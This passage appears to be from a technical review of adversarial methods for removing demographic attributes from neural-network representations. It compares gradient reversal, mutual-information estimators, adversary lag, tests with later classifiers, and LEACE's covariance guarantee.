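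For a neural network's features, $p(s|z)$ is unknown, so a trained network's $q(s|z)$ has to replace it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is then not guaranteed in general to be an upper bound, but they prove that it remains one as long as $q$ fits the true pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones, measured by KL divergence. An always-wrong adversary violates that condition. When $s$ is an attribute, the learned estimate is the adversary's loss on random labels minus its loss on the true ones, the same two quantities that Feutry and colleagues compare.

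The table applies all of these to the earlier example, in which Z indicates gender with 90% probability. In the second column, the encoder has swapped its codes for women and men but the other network has not yet retrained. All values are in nats.

| Quantity that the encoder minimises | Trained network | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal's bound, or MINE | 0.368 | −1.390 |
| CLUB with learned probabilities | 0.879 | −0.879 |
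| IRENE's score | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| True I(Z;S) | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Swapping the codes removes no information, but it lowers every estimate except IRENE's. The objection to gradient reversal therefore also applies to MINE and the learned version of CLUB, and both depend on the same remedy, retraining the second network. IRENE's estimate doesn't have this problem, but it underestimates the mutual information even when the adversary is at its best.

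### Results with different estimators

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, argue that comparing a digit's features only with its own colour label misses related colours. The features of a red 0, for example, may still correlate with pink or ruby. They train separate branches to extract task features and colour features. Their estimator treats the task features of one image and the colour features of any similarly coloured image as a true pair.

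The table shows test accuracy on the coloured digits, in percent.

| Method | Strongest colour shortcut | Weakest colour shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 47.6 | 87.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.8 | 95.5 |
| Ragonesi and colleagues | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, without cross-sample pairs | 89.6 | 98.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, full method | 94.3 | 98.5 |

Ragonesi and colleagues' score of 86.4% has a spread of 5.2 points over three runs, so its lead over Kim and colleagues' score is uncertain. The two methods did about equally well at recognising gender from faces without relying on age. On the harder test, Ragonesi and colleagues' method scored 68.4% against 68.0% for Kim and colleagues' with the first training set, and 63.1% against 64.2% with the second.

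Zhu and colleagues prove that their estimator is never above the simpler one in the fourth row, so the gain from cross-sample pairs did not come from a tighter bound. The simpler estimator's best possible value is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between true and shuffled pairs, minus $2\log 2$, which is never above zero. It can therefore rank representations by how strongly they depend on colour, but it cannot measure how many bits remain. Zhu and colleagues say they are not interested in the exact value.

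Cheng and colleagues compared upper and lower bounds in a domain adaptation system that split each image's features into a content part and a domain part and minimised the mutual information between them. When only the photographs of house numbers were labelled and the network had to classify handwritten digits, three lower-bound estimators gave accuracies of 83.4% to 86.5%, and a faster version of CLUB, which is an upper bound, gave 90.6%. But using an upper bound was evidently not enough to ensure good results, since another gave only 81.5% and a third was so numerically unstable that the training loss did not fall.

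These comparisons measure task accuracy, not leakage. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) measured leakage by training fresh classifiers on a language model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The classifiers identified gender with 67.2% balanced accuracy without debiasing, 56.9% after gradient reversal and 61.7% after what the paper calls mutual information reduction. For the dialect of tweets, the figures were 93.0%, 84.5% and 87.3%. The last method minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two groups' average features after a fixed transformation, which is not strictly an estimate of mutual information. The comparison therefore does not show how MINE, CLUB or IRENE would have done.

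### Pruning a trained network

De Moura Matos and colleagues use IRENE's score in BISE, a 2026 method that removes parts of a trained network without changing the remaining weights. BISE trains one number for each neuron or filter and removes those whose number is negative. For a small network that reads digits on coloured backgrounds, it trains 240 numbers instead of 531,210 weights.

An adversary, here a single linear layer, first learns to predict the attribute from the frozen network's features. BISE then alternates between training the adversary and adjusting the numbers to lower the task loss plus the score. The task loss gives extra weight to the rare examples that contradict the shortcut, such as a digit on an unusual background.

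When the background colour matched the digit in 99.7% of the training images, pruning removed 35% of the parameters and raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 66.1% to 90.8%. Training the remaining weights further raised it to 95.9%. On CelebA, with hair colour as the task and gender as the shortcut, pruning removed two-thirds of the parameters and raised accuracy from 76.5% to about 90%. For a language model that detects toxic comments, accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 59.6% to 80.4%. When 99.9% of the digits matched their backgrounds, the original network did no better than guessing, and pruning raised its accuracy only from 10.0% to 15.7%, possibly because the network contained no useful part that ignored colour.

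The ablation study, on digits with 99% matching backgrounds, shows how little of the accuracy comes from the mutual-information score.

| Extra weight for rare examples | Mutual-information score | Accuracy (%) | Parameters removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9 | 5.8 |
| Yes | No | 96.0 | 18.5 |
| No | Yes | 91.1 | 18.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1 | 20.9 |

Reweighting accounts for almost all of the improvement. The score alone led to more pruning but slightly lower accuracy. De Moura Matos and colleagues suggest that the extra pruning reflects a loss of features related to the background colour, but the ablation does not measure how well a classifier could still predict that colour.

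The score is a lower bound on the information that Z contains about the attribute. De Moura Matos and colleagues also describe it as an upper bound on the information that the task classifier's predictions reveal about the attribute, provided that the adversary predicts the attribute perfectly. They concede in their supplement that this condition cannot always hold. It must fail if the method works, because no adversary can predict an attribute perfectly from features that no longer contain it.

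## Whether the adversary keeps up during training

The objection to gradient reversal assumes that the adversary falls behind the encoder, while the defence assumes that it relearns fully after every encoder step, so the dispute depends on what happens in real training. Roy and Boddeti note that engineers most often update all the networks at once, one gradient step each. This schedule does not guarantee that the adversary reaches its best response, or that it stays fixed.

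### How the labels can keep flipping

Suppose the encoder turns each photograph into a single number, +1 for women and −1 for men. The adversary multiplies this number by a weight of 2.2 and converts the result into a probability that the photograph shows a woman.

1. The adversary gives the true gender a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.105 nats.
2. The encoder raises the loss by exchanging the two codes. The adversary's weight is still 2.2, so the true gender now gets 0.1 and the loss is 2.303 nats.
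3. The adversary changes its weight to −2.2, and its loss falls back to 0.105.
4. The encoder exchanges the codes again, the loss returns to 2.303, and the adversary goes back to 2.2.

The code identifies gender perfectly at every step, but the adversary is right only half the time over the whole cycle, so its average accuracy matches random guessing. Its average loss of 1.204 nats would reveal the problem, because it is well above the 0.693 nats of a 50–50 guess.

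Real encoders change Z gradually, so if Z is a single number, the two groups have to meet before they can change places. When they meet, Z contains no information about gender, but gradient reversal still pushes at half strength, so the encoder overshoots unless the adversary's weight has also reached zero. If Z has two or more numbers, the encoder can rotate the groups around each other without bringing them together, so gender can be read from Z throughout.

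Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) describe this kind of oscillation in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. They write that once the encoder reaches its optimum, the adversary can flip the sign of its prediction. Their warning concerns the incorrect-label loss when the representations of both groups are changing. In a generative adversarial network the real images stay fixed, and their own method likewise freezes the encoder for one image collection and adapts only the encoder for the other. A debiasing encoder, however, processes women and men with the same weights, so the representations of both groups change. Gradient reversal is presumably prone to the same oscillation, although the paper does not say so.

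### When the adversary is too far ahead

Tzeng and colleagues object to gradient reversal itself for almost the opposite reason. Early in training the adversary learns quickly, and the gradient it passes to the encoder vanishes.

A logistic adversary shows how long the delay could be. Suppose gradient reversal acts directly on a fixed adversary's logit, with a step size of 1. Reducing the probability of the true class from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 103 steps, and reducing it from 0.999 to 0.5 takes about 1,000. With the incorrect-label loss, going from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about six steps.

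Training the adversary more helps against flipping but can make vanishing gradients worse. If women and men have completely separate codes, $H(S|Z)$ is zero and stays zero when the codes move slightly. A best-response adversary then gives the encoder the correct gradient, which is zero. Limiting the size of the adversary's weights, as Hamm did, preserves some gradient but makes the adversary slightly worse.

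*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks for language models, suggests a similar explanation for its results. Its method alternates between training a classifier on the model's internal representations and training the model against that classifier. This worked better than a gradient reversal layer, possibly because a representation that is very typical of its class produces only a small gradient, which is when the main network most needs a large one.

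### A game with two weights

Roy and Boddeti tested stability with three linear networks of one weight each: an encoder ($w_1$), an adversary ($w_2$) and a task classifier ($w_3$). The four samples all have the input 1 and cover every combination of task label and attribute label. Training started near the point where all three weights are zero. They report that, with $w_3$ fixed at zero, raising cross-entropy made the other two weights rotate around this point without converging, while raising entropy made them converge.

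The equations are short enough to check. The encoder outputs $w_1$, so the adversary's logit is $w_1w_2$. With balanced labels, the derivative of its cross-entropy with respect to the logit is $\sigma(w_1w_2)-\tfrac12$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The encoder ascends the loss and the adversary descends it:

$$\dot w_1 = \big(\sigma(w_1w_2)-\tfrac12\big)\,w_2, \qquad \dot w_2 = -\big(\sigma(w_1w_2)-\tfrac12\big)\,w_1$$

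Multiplying the first equation by $w_1$, the second by $w_2$ and adding them gives zero, so $w_1^2+w_2^2$ never changes and the path lies on a circle. The bracket has the same sign as $w_1w_2$, so $w_2$ always shrinks. Both weights stop when it reaches zero, so the path doesn't go round the circle. From $(0.01, 0.01)$, it covers an eighth of the circle and ends at $(0.014, 0)$. Roy and Boddeti are therefore right that the path misses $(0,0)$, but the rotation they report does not follow from the game as they describe it.

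For the entropy target, the equations near zero are approximately

$$\dot w_1 = -\tfrac14\,w_1w_2^2, \qquad \dot w_2 = -\tfrac14\,w_1^2w_2$$

Both weights shrink, and $w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays almost constant. The path reaches $(0,0)$ only if the weights start equal in size. From $(0.01, 0.005)$, it stops at about $(0.0087, 0)$. So with balanced labels, both methods converge, usually to different points.

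Unequal classes do produce a cycle under cross-entropy. If 80% of the labels are "woman", 0.8 replaces ½ in the brackets. Suppose training starts at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. The adversary has no constant term, so it can learn the 80% only by multiplying the encoder's output. On this circle its logit never exceeds 0.5, a probability of 0.62, so it never reaches 0.8 and the path circles forever. The encoder's weight changes sign, then the adversary's does, then the encoder's changes again.

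A faster adversary can end this cycle. If $w_2$ learns eight times as fast as $w_1$, the circle becomes an ellipse on which the adversary's output reaches 0.8, where both gradients are zero. From this starting point, the ratio of learning rates must be at least about 7.7 for the cycle to end.

Roy and Boddeti found that both methods converged when they changed the adversary's logit to $z^2+b_2$, where $z$ is the encoder's output and $b_2$ is the adversary's only weight. Writing $u$ for the logit, the equations for cross-entropy combine to

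$$\dot u = -(1-4w_1^2)\big(\sigma(u)-\tfrac12\big)$$

The 1 comes from the adversary and the $4w_1^2$ from the encoder. At $w_1=0.01$, the adversary changes the logit 2,500 times as fast as the encoder does, so the adversary stays close to its best response and the output settles at 50–50.

None of these versions can test leakage, because every sample has the same input. Whatever the weights are, Z is the same for every sample and so contains no information about the attribute.

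### What happens to the adversary in real training

The clearest evidence that an adversary can fall behind during training comes from *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018). Its main network judged physical stability, while an adversary was trained to predict a misleading cue, local stability, from the network's features. After 120 epochs of adversarial training, the researchers froze the main network and continued training the adversary. The adversary's performance recovered to that of a classifier trained on a network that had never been trained to hide the cue. The paper concludes that the main network had retained the information and hidden it from the adversary by constantly changing the representation.

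Moyer and colleagues saw a similar gap with an adversarial method. The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted the attribute badly, but one trained afterwards predicted it easily. They describe the encoder and adversary as stuck in local minima, which is a different failure from never settling, but they allow that the later adversary may simply have been stronger. Either explanation fits Pittaluga and colleagues' results, in which the adversaries scored about 50% during training and fresh classifiers reached 84%.

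More recent measurements do not show confidently wrong adversaries. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added gradient reversal to four networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In every run at full reversal strength, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 nats of the entropy of the group frequencies. For gender in their Open University data, that entropy is 0.692 nats. An adversary that always guessed wrong could come that close only by giving the true gender an average probability of at least 0.498.

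At a tenth of the strength, the adversary on one network finished with a loss of 0.666 nats, and on another its loss dipped to 0.562 partway through training. The adversary could therefore learn when the encoder was trained less strongly against it. But on the most accurate type of network, the adversary stayed at chance at the weaker setting too.

Dang and colleagues interpret the chance-level loss as a sign that the features contain little that the adversary could use. An adversary that has fallen behind the changing representation could produce the same loss. If the representation keeps shifting, no fixed rule works for long, and an adversary that learns slowly does best by ignoring Z and outputting the group frequencies. Dang and colleagues did not train a fresh classifier on the frozen features, so their measurements are consistent with either explanation.

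*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* plots the adversary's loss throughout training. The loss rose and then levelled off with gradient reversal, but fell sharply without it. The researchers treat the rise as evidence that the encoder was suppressing the attributes, but the loss would also rise if the adversary were adapting too slowly to changes in the encoder.

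### Faster adversaries and better steps

Engineers can keep the cross-entropy objective and give the adversary more steps or larger ones, but there is no settled practice. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary five times the encoder's learning rate. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) gives its adversaries a tenth of the main model's learning rate, but trains them for 100 epochs and the main model for 60. Both papers use versions of the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients, so the learning rates roughly determine how far each network moves per step.

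There is little direct evidence that speed alone reduces leakage. The alternating schedule in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* is encouraging, but the method also trains the main network differently from gradient reversal.

Another approach is to make each step more accurate. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse gradient reversal as a game between the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. Near an equilibrium, the weights may spiral inwards if they change continuously, but steps of finite size push them outwards. Training converges only if the learning rate is below a limit, and the limit is lower when the weights rotate quickly compared with the pull towards the equilibrium. In one example the pull is 3 and the rotation about 99, for which their formula gives a limit of about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, apparently a slip.)

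Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with a Runge–Kutta method, which computes the gradient, takes a trial step, computes the gradient again and moves by the average of the two. Each step takes less than twice as long. On a task where the network learns from synthetic images and must recognise real objects, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a newer adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third of the training steps. These experiments show more stable training and better transfer, but they do not measure how well a later classifier could tell synthetic images from real ones.

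### Several adversaries

It may be harder for an encoder to evade several adversaries than one. According to Han and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, different weights on the adversarial loss, several adversaries at once, and restarting the adversary at regular intervals. Using several adversaries worked best, but classifiers trained afterwards could generally still detect the attribute.

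Han and colleagues suspected that adversaries used together learn nearly the same features, so they trained three with an extra penalty whenever their hidden features overlapped. The task was to label tweets as happy or sad, and the attribute to be removed was whether a tweet resembled African American or Standard American English. They then tested how often a linear classifier could identify the dialect. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

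| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Dialect accuracy, from hidden layer | Dialect accuracy, from model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 84.5 | 61.1 |
| Repeated linear projection | 68.5 | 66.6 | 66.2 |

Diversity among the adversaries made the sentiment predictions fairer. The gap in true positive rate between dialects fell from 13.0 points with one adversary to 8.4, and its standard deviation across runs halved. But no arrangement of adversaries removed much dialect information from the hidden layer, which was their input.

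Han and colleagues partly blame the pretrained language model, which they kept fixed beneath two trainable layers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the projection method in the last row used the same fixed model and lowered the figure to 66.6%. Limited adversary capacity cannot be the whole explanation either, since each adversary was a three-layer network and a linear classifier was enough to detect the dialect. Either the adversaries were far from their best response or the encoder's objective gave too little weight to raising their loss. The adversaries' low learning rate makes the first explanation plausible.

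### Adversaries solved exactly

If the adversary is simple enough, its best response can be computed directly. In *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, Ferber, Gupta and colleagues train a logistic adversary to its optimum before each encoder step. They then differentiate through the whole fit, so the encoder's gradient accounts for how the adversary's weights will change.

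For cross-entropy, the envelope theorem makes most of that second part redundant, leaving only a small term from a penalty on large weights. Any gain over ordinary alternating training therefore probably comes mainly from training the adversary fully. For the entropy target, differentiating through the fit does matter.

Ferber and colleagues varied the strength of the adversarial loss. They recorded the best task accuracy among runs in which a later logistic classifier's accuracy on the attribute stayed below a given limit. The table shows their results for cross-entropy, in percent, at one of the stricter limits for each dataset.

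| Dataset and attribute | Limit on later classifier | Task accuracy, alternating training | Task accuracy, fully trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 99 | 54.3 | 70.1 |
| Heritage Health, age group | 30 | no run qualified | 81.7 |
| Adult, gender | 68 | 81.6 | 82.5 |
| German, gender | 90 | 69.7 | 72.0 |

The fully trained adversary does better in every row, but the largest gain is little evidence of removal, because that row's 99% limit allows race to be predicted almost perfectly. The Adult row is more useful because its limit is close to the 67.8% expected from guessing, and the fully trained adversary still improves task accuracy by nearly a point. Both the adversary and the later classifier were logistic, so the table doesn't show what a more flexible attacker could recover.

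OptNet-ARL, the method in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, predicts the attribute with a more flexible adversary, kernel ridge regression. This adversary can fit nonlinear relationships, and the method computes its exact solution for each batch. The loss is squared error rather than cross-entropy. For a binary attribute, the lowest possible squared error is the average of $p(1-p)$ over $z$, where $p$ is the true probability of one class given $z$. Like $H(S|Z)$, this average is highest only when Z and S are independent.

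The paper proves that no encoder trained against approximate networks can achieve both a lower task loss and a higher adversary loss than one trained against exact networks, with both losses measured at their minimum. The proof assumes that the encoder finds its own global optimum, which gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee.

On the German credit data, a classifier trained afterwards identified the age group 87.1% of the time after ordinary adversarial training, about the same as from the original data. After OptNet-ARL it was right 80.1% of the time, close to the 81% expected from guessing, and the standard deviation over five runs fell from 5.7 to 1.5 points. Task accuracy was about the same. The comparison may not isolate the effect of the adversary because, according to the paper's text, the other methods used representations of 50 numbers and OptNet-ARL used a single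 number. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to detect smiling and the attribute was gender, all the methods hid gender without losing accuracy. Ordinary training can evidently succeed when the task and the attribute are almost independent.

*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) also uses an adversary with an exact solution, an ordinary linear regression. This adversary takes the main model's prediction errors as input instead of Z, so the paper addresses a related but different problem.

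### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how far the adversary lags behind the encoder by saving both at regular intervals during training. For each saved encoder, they would train new adversaries until their loss on unseen data stopped falling. The saved adversary's loss minus the lowest loss found would estimate the lag, and $H(S)$ minus the lowest loss would give a lower bound on the information about S left in Z.

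Continuing to train the saved adversary on the frozen encoder would help identify the cause. If it soon matched the best new adversary, it had fallen behind during training. If it still scored lower while a fresh adversary of the same design succeeded, it was stuck in a local minimum. If only a larger network succeeded, it had lacked capacity. Testing each saved adversary on later encoders would also reveal flipping, which would make an old adversary score well below chance.

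The whole procedure should be repeated with 1, 10 and 100 adversary steps per encoder step, with the same encoder, data and $\lambda$. If both staleness and leakage fell as the adversary took more steps, the defenders would be right that the training schedule is at fault. If leakage stayed high while staleness was close to zero, the cause would have to be something else, such as a small $\lambda$ or a task that depends on the attribute.

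## Whether a confused adversary means the attribute is gone

Even an adversary that is always optimal for the current encoder can fail to detect the attribute in Z. Suppose that Z is a single number z, with z = −1 for half the women, z = +1 for the other half, and z = 0 for every man. A logistic adversary computes $wz+b$ and converts it into a probability that the photograph shows a woman. A nonzero $w$ raises this probability for half the women and lowers it for the other half, and the cross-entropy rises more for the second group than it falls for the first. With equal numbers of women and men, the best such adversary therefore sets $w$ to zero and outputs 0.5 for everyone.

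This representation satisfies every target that depends on the adversary. Cross-entropy is at its ceiling of 0.693 nats. The adversary's output matches the uniform target, so its entropy is also at its maximum. IRENE's score is zero, and so are the MINE and CLUB estimates if their networks are linear in z. Since $w$ is zero, no gradient reaches the encoder, so training leaves Z unchanged. But z² is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so a classifier that squares z is always right.

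*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, describes what an adversary can measure using predictive $\mathcal V$-information, where $\mathcal V$ is the family of classifiers that the adversary comes from:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to S) = \min_{\text{constant } q} \text{cross-entropy} \;-\; \min_{q\in\mathcal V} \text{cross-entropy}$$

This quantity is at most $I(Z;S)$. In the example, it is zero for linear classifiers and one bit for classifiers that can square z. If even a perfectly trained adversary does no better than chance, this shows only that no classifier in its family can predict $S$ from $Z$ better than chance.

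A network with one hidden layer would solve this example easily. But real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and a network that is too small or badly trained can miss patterns in them.

### What later classifiers found in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg tested gradient reversal on two collections of tweets. The first supplied 166,000 training tweets, with race labels that its creators had predicted from each user's location and words. The second came from 436 people and supplied 160,000 training tweets. Annotators had looked up each person's gender and age group (18–34 or 35 and over). The main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Both the tasks and the attributes were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

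The encoder was a recurrent network, and the adversary had one hidden layer. The fresh classifier, called the attacker, had the same architecture as the adversary. The table shows accuracy in percent on 10,000 other tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after gradient reversal | Task, no adversary | Task, after gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
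| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The adversary's final accuracy was within four points of 50% in every row, yet the attacker's accuracy on gender had fallen by only 1.6 points. Anyone relying on the adversary's score would have wrongly concluded that the attributes were gone. Limited capacity can't explain the gap, because the attacker was no more powerful than the adversary. The adversary must have been short of its best response, perhaps because its training had lagged behind the encoder's.

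Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had removed the attributes from the training tweets but failed to generalise to new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attributes were still readable even in the data the adversary had trained on. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, the attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7%, compared with 56.0% before.

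Strengthening the adversary helped unevenly. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% in the sentiment task, and on gender from 58.5% to 54.1%. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task. With a single adversary of 5,000 hidden units, the attacker still predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than with no adversary.

They also combined parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained with five, to locate the remaining information about race. The attacker's accuracy was 59.3% with the first encoder's word vectors and the second's recurrent network, and 67.8% with the opposite combination. Most of the leakage therefore came through the recurrent network, which reads the words in order.

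### Testing the leakage on new people

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether the attackers had learned anything that applied beyond the original sample. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the trained attackers to other data. The test tweets from the original collection were written by people who were not in the training set. The table shows the attackers' accuracy in percent.

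| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Twitter collection | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

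Most of the leakage disappeared outside the original collection, even for the encoder without an adversary, so there was little general information about gender or age for an adversary to remove. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to the sample, which would not bias a model's decisions about new people. They also showed 28 volunteers the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender most confidently, and the volunteers could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

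Two results fit this conclusion less well. Accuracy in predicting age in blogs was 55.1% after adversarial training, higher than without it. Accuracy in predicting the gender of the 100 new authors was 52.6% over about 49,600 tweets, which would be 11 standard errors above chance if the tweets were independent. They are not, because each author wrote hundreds of them, but the result is still not clear evidence that nothing carried over.

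The study did not retest race, the attribute that leaked most in the original experiments. Barrett and colleagues object to testing an attacker on a random part of the sample it was trained on. They state that their results do not show whether adversarial training is a good or poor method.

How much this matters depends on why the attribute is being removed. A hiring model scores people outside its training data, so a correlation that holds only for 436 Twitter users does little harm. But if a company has to protect those 436 users, an attacker with labels for some of their tweets could exploit the correlation.

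### How many labels a classifier needs

Accuracy after training does not show how hard the attribute was to learn. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) therefore also measures minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the attribute labels to someone who already has the representations.

The sender splits the data into blocks. The first block goes at the full price of $\log_2 C$ bits per label, where $C$ is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. The total is

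$$L = t_1\log_2 C \;-\; \sum_i\ \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 q_i(s_n|z_n)$$

where $q_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $t_i$ examples. In this study, $t_i$ rose from 0.1% of the data to all of it in eleven steps. The total is a cross-entropy added up over the course of learning, so it is small if a few labels are enough to learn the attribute.

Description length can give a very different result from accuracy. On one dialogue dataset, fine-tuning a language model for sentiment lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a later gender classifier only from 72.3% to 70.2%, but the description length rose from 192.4 to 311.9. Gender was almost as predictable as before, but a classifier needed many more examples to learn it.

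The researchers' own method, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a small network after the language model and trains both to raise the entropy of an adversary's output. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning, with F1 in percent.

| Dataset and attribute | F1, fine-tuned | F1, scrubbed | Length, fine-tuned | Length, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, race | 81.7 | 58.2 | 176.2 | 290.6 |
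| Tweets, gender | 68.6 | 48.6 | 267.6 | 313.9 |
| Tweets, age | 59.0 | 50.5 | 295.4 | 315.1 |
| Biographies, gender | 62.3 | 57.1 | 448.9 | 449.5 |

The lengths rank the representations but do not measure how much information is left. The paper's table gives no unit, but the sizes suggest thousands of bits. If so, the gender labels of 160,000 tweets take about 1.96 bits each after scrubbing, whereas assigning each gender a probability of 50% every time would take one bit per label. The classifiers must then have been overconfident on new blocks, so part of the length comes from their poor probability estimates rather than from missing information.

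Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also observed the reversed labels that critics of gradient reversal describe. They tried an extra loss that penalises the encoder for any probability the adversary gives to the true class. With two classes, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the opposite class, and a later classifier could still recover the attribute. They give no figures for this result, but they used the extra loss only on a dataset with three gender labels.

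### Testing a frozen encoder

The classifiers used to test Adversarial Scrubber were standard small networks with default settings. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) retested it and several other methods on fine-tuned language models with a wider range of classifiers. Even the best of these methods left the attribute 12 to 14 points more predictable than a constant guess.

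Akbari and colleagues trained a neural network with three random seeds and a support vector machine, which can draw very irregular boundaries, with seven settings. They reported the highest of the ten accuracies. In one case, the neural networks did no better than chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which showed that the information had been present when they first failed to detect it.

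A reasonable test of a frozen encoder would go as follows:

1. Collect labelled examples from people who were not in the encoder's training data, and divide the people, not just the examples, into training, validation and test groups.
2. Train a logistic classifier, neural networks of several sizes, a support vector machine and a random forest to predict the attribute from Z. Repeat with different seeds.
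3. Choose the best classifier on the validation group, and score only that one on the test group. Picking the highest of many test scores would exaggerate the leakage.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of always answering with the most common class, and its cross-entropy with the entropy of the class frequencies.
5. Repeat the test on data from another source if the encoder will be used there.

Cross-entropy should be reported in bits alongside accuracy because representations that leak very different amounts of information can give the same accuracy. Suppose a classifier predicts a balanced two-valued attribute from Z with 55% accuracy. If every prediction is 55% reliable, Z leaks 0.007 bits per person. If Z reveals the attribute with certainty for a tenth of the people and contains no information about it for the rest, accuracy is also 55%, but the leak averages 0.1 bits per person, 14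 times as much. The second case is clearly worse for privacy, at least for the people whose attribute Z reveals.

A classifier whose cross-entropy is higher than the entropy of the class frequencies is overconfident or has overfitted, and needs recalibrating before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

Accuracy below chance can also indicate leakage, since anyone can reverse the attacker's answers. With one setting of the adversary's weight, Elazar and Goldberg found that the attacker predicted gender correctly 42.8% of the time, which they count as no less informative than 57.2%. An attacker trained on true labels shouldn't normally score below chance, so the pattern it learned must have reversed between the training and test tweets. Anyone who plans to reverse the answers should therefore use one set of people to decide whether to do so and another to check the result.

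This rule applies only when the classes are balanced. If 90% of the people are women, always answering "woman" gives 90% accuracy and tossing a coin gives only 50%, though neither answer depends on the person. Averaging the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men avoids the problem, since both strategies then score 50%.

No list of classifiers can prove that the attribute is gone. *LEACE* points out that a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. The mutual information between the two would then be at its maximum, but no feasible classifier could read the attribute without the key.

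### What zero covariance guarantees

*LEACE* proves a guarantee that does not depend on an adversary. For cross-entropy or any other convex loss, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every feature in Z has zero covariance with the attribute, or equivalently, every group has the same average representation.

For two classes, the proof for cross-entropy is short. Code women as $s=1$ and men as $s=0$, and let $\pi$ be the share of women. The best constant guess gives "woman" a probability of $\pi$ for everyone and puts no weight on Z. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is

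$$\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial w} = \text{average }(\pi - s)\,z = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)$$

If the covariance is not zero, a small step in the weights lowers the loss. If it is zero, the gradient is zero, and since the loss is convex in the weights, the constant guess is the best linear classifier.

LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name, edits the representation to make the covariance zero while changing it as little as possible:

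$$z' = z - W^{+}PW\,(z-\bar z)$$

$\bar z$ is the average representation, and $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. $P$ keeps only the directions that covary with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The method finds the part of each representation that predicts the attribute linearly and subtracts it. For a two-valued attribute, that part lies along at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so little else is lost. When the researchers removed gender from a language model's features for short biographies, logistic classifiers could no longer predict it better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

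The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers because zero covariance only means that the groups have equal averages. In the example with z at −1, 0 and +1, women and men both average 0, so the covariance is zero. LEACE would leave this representation unchanged, although squaring z identifies everyone's gender.

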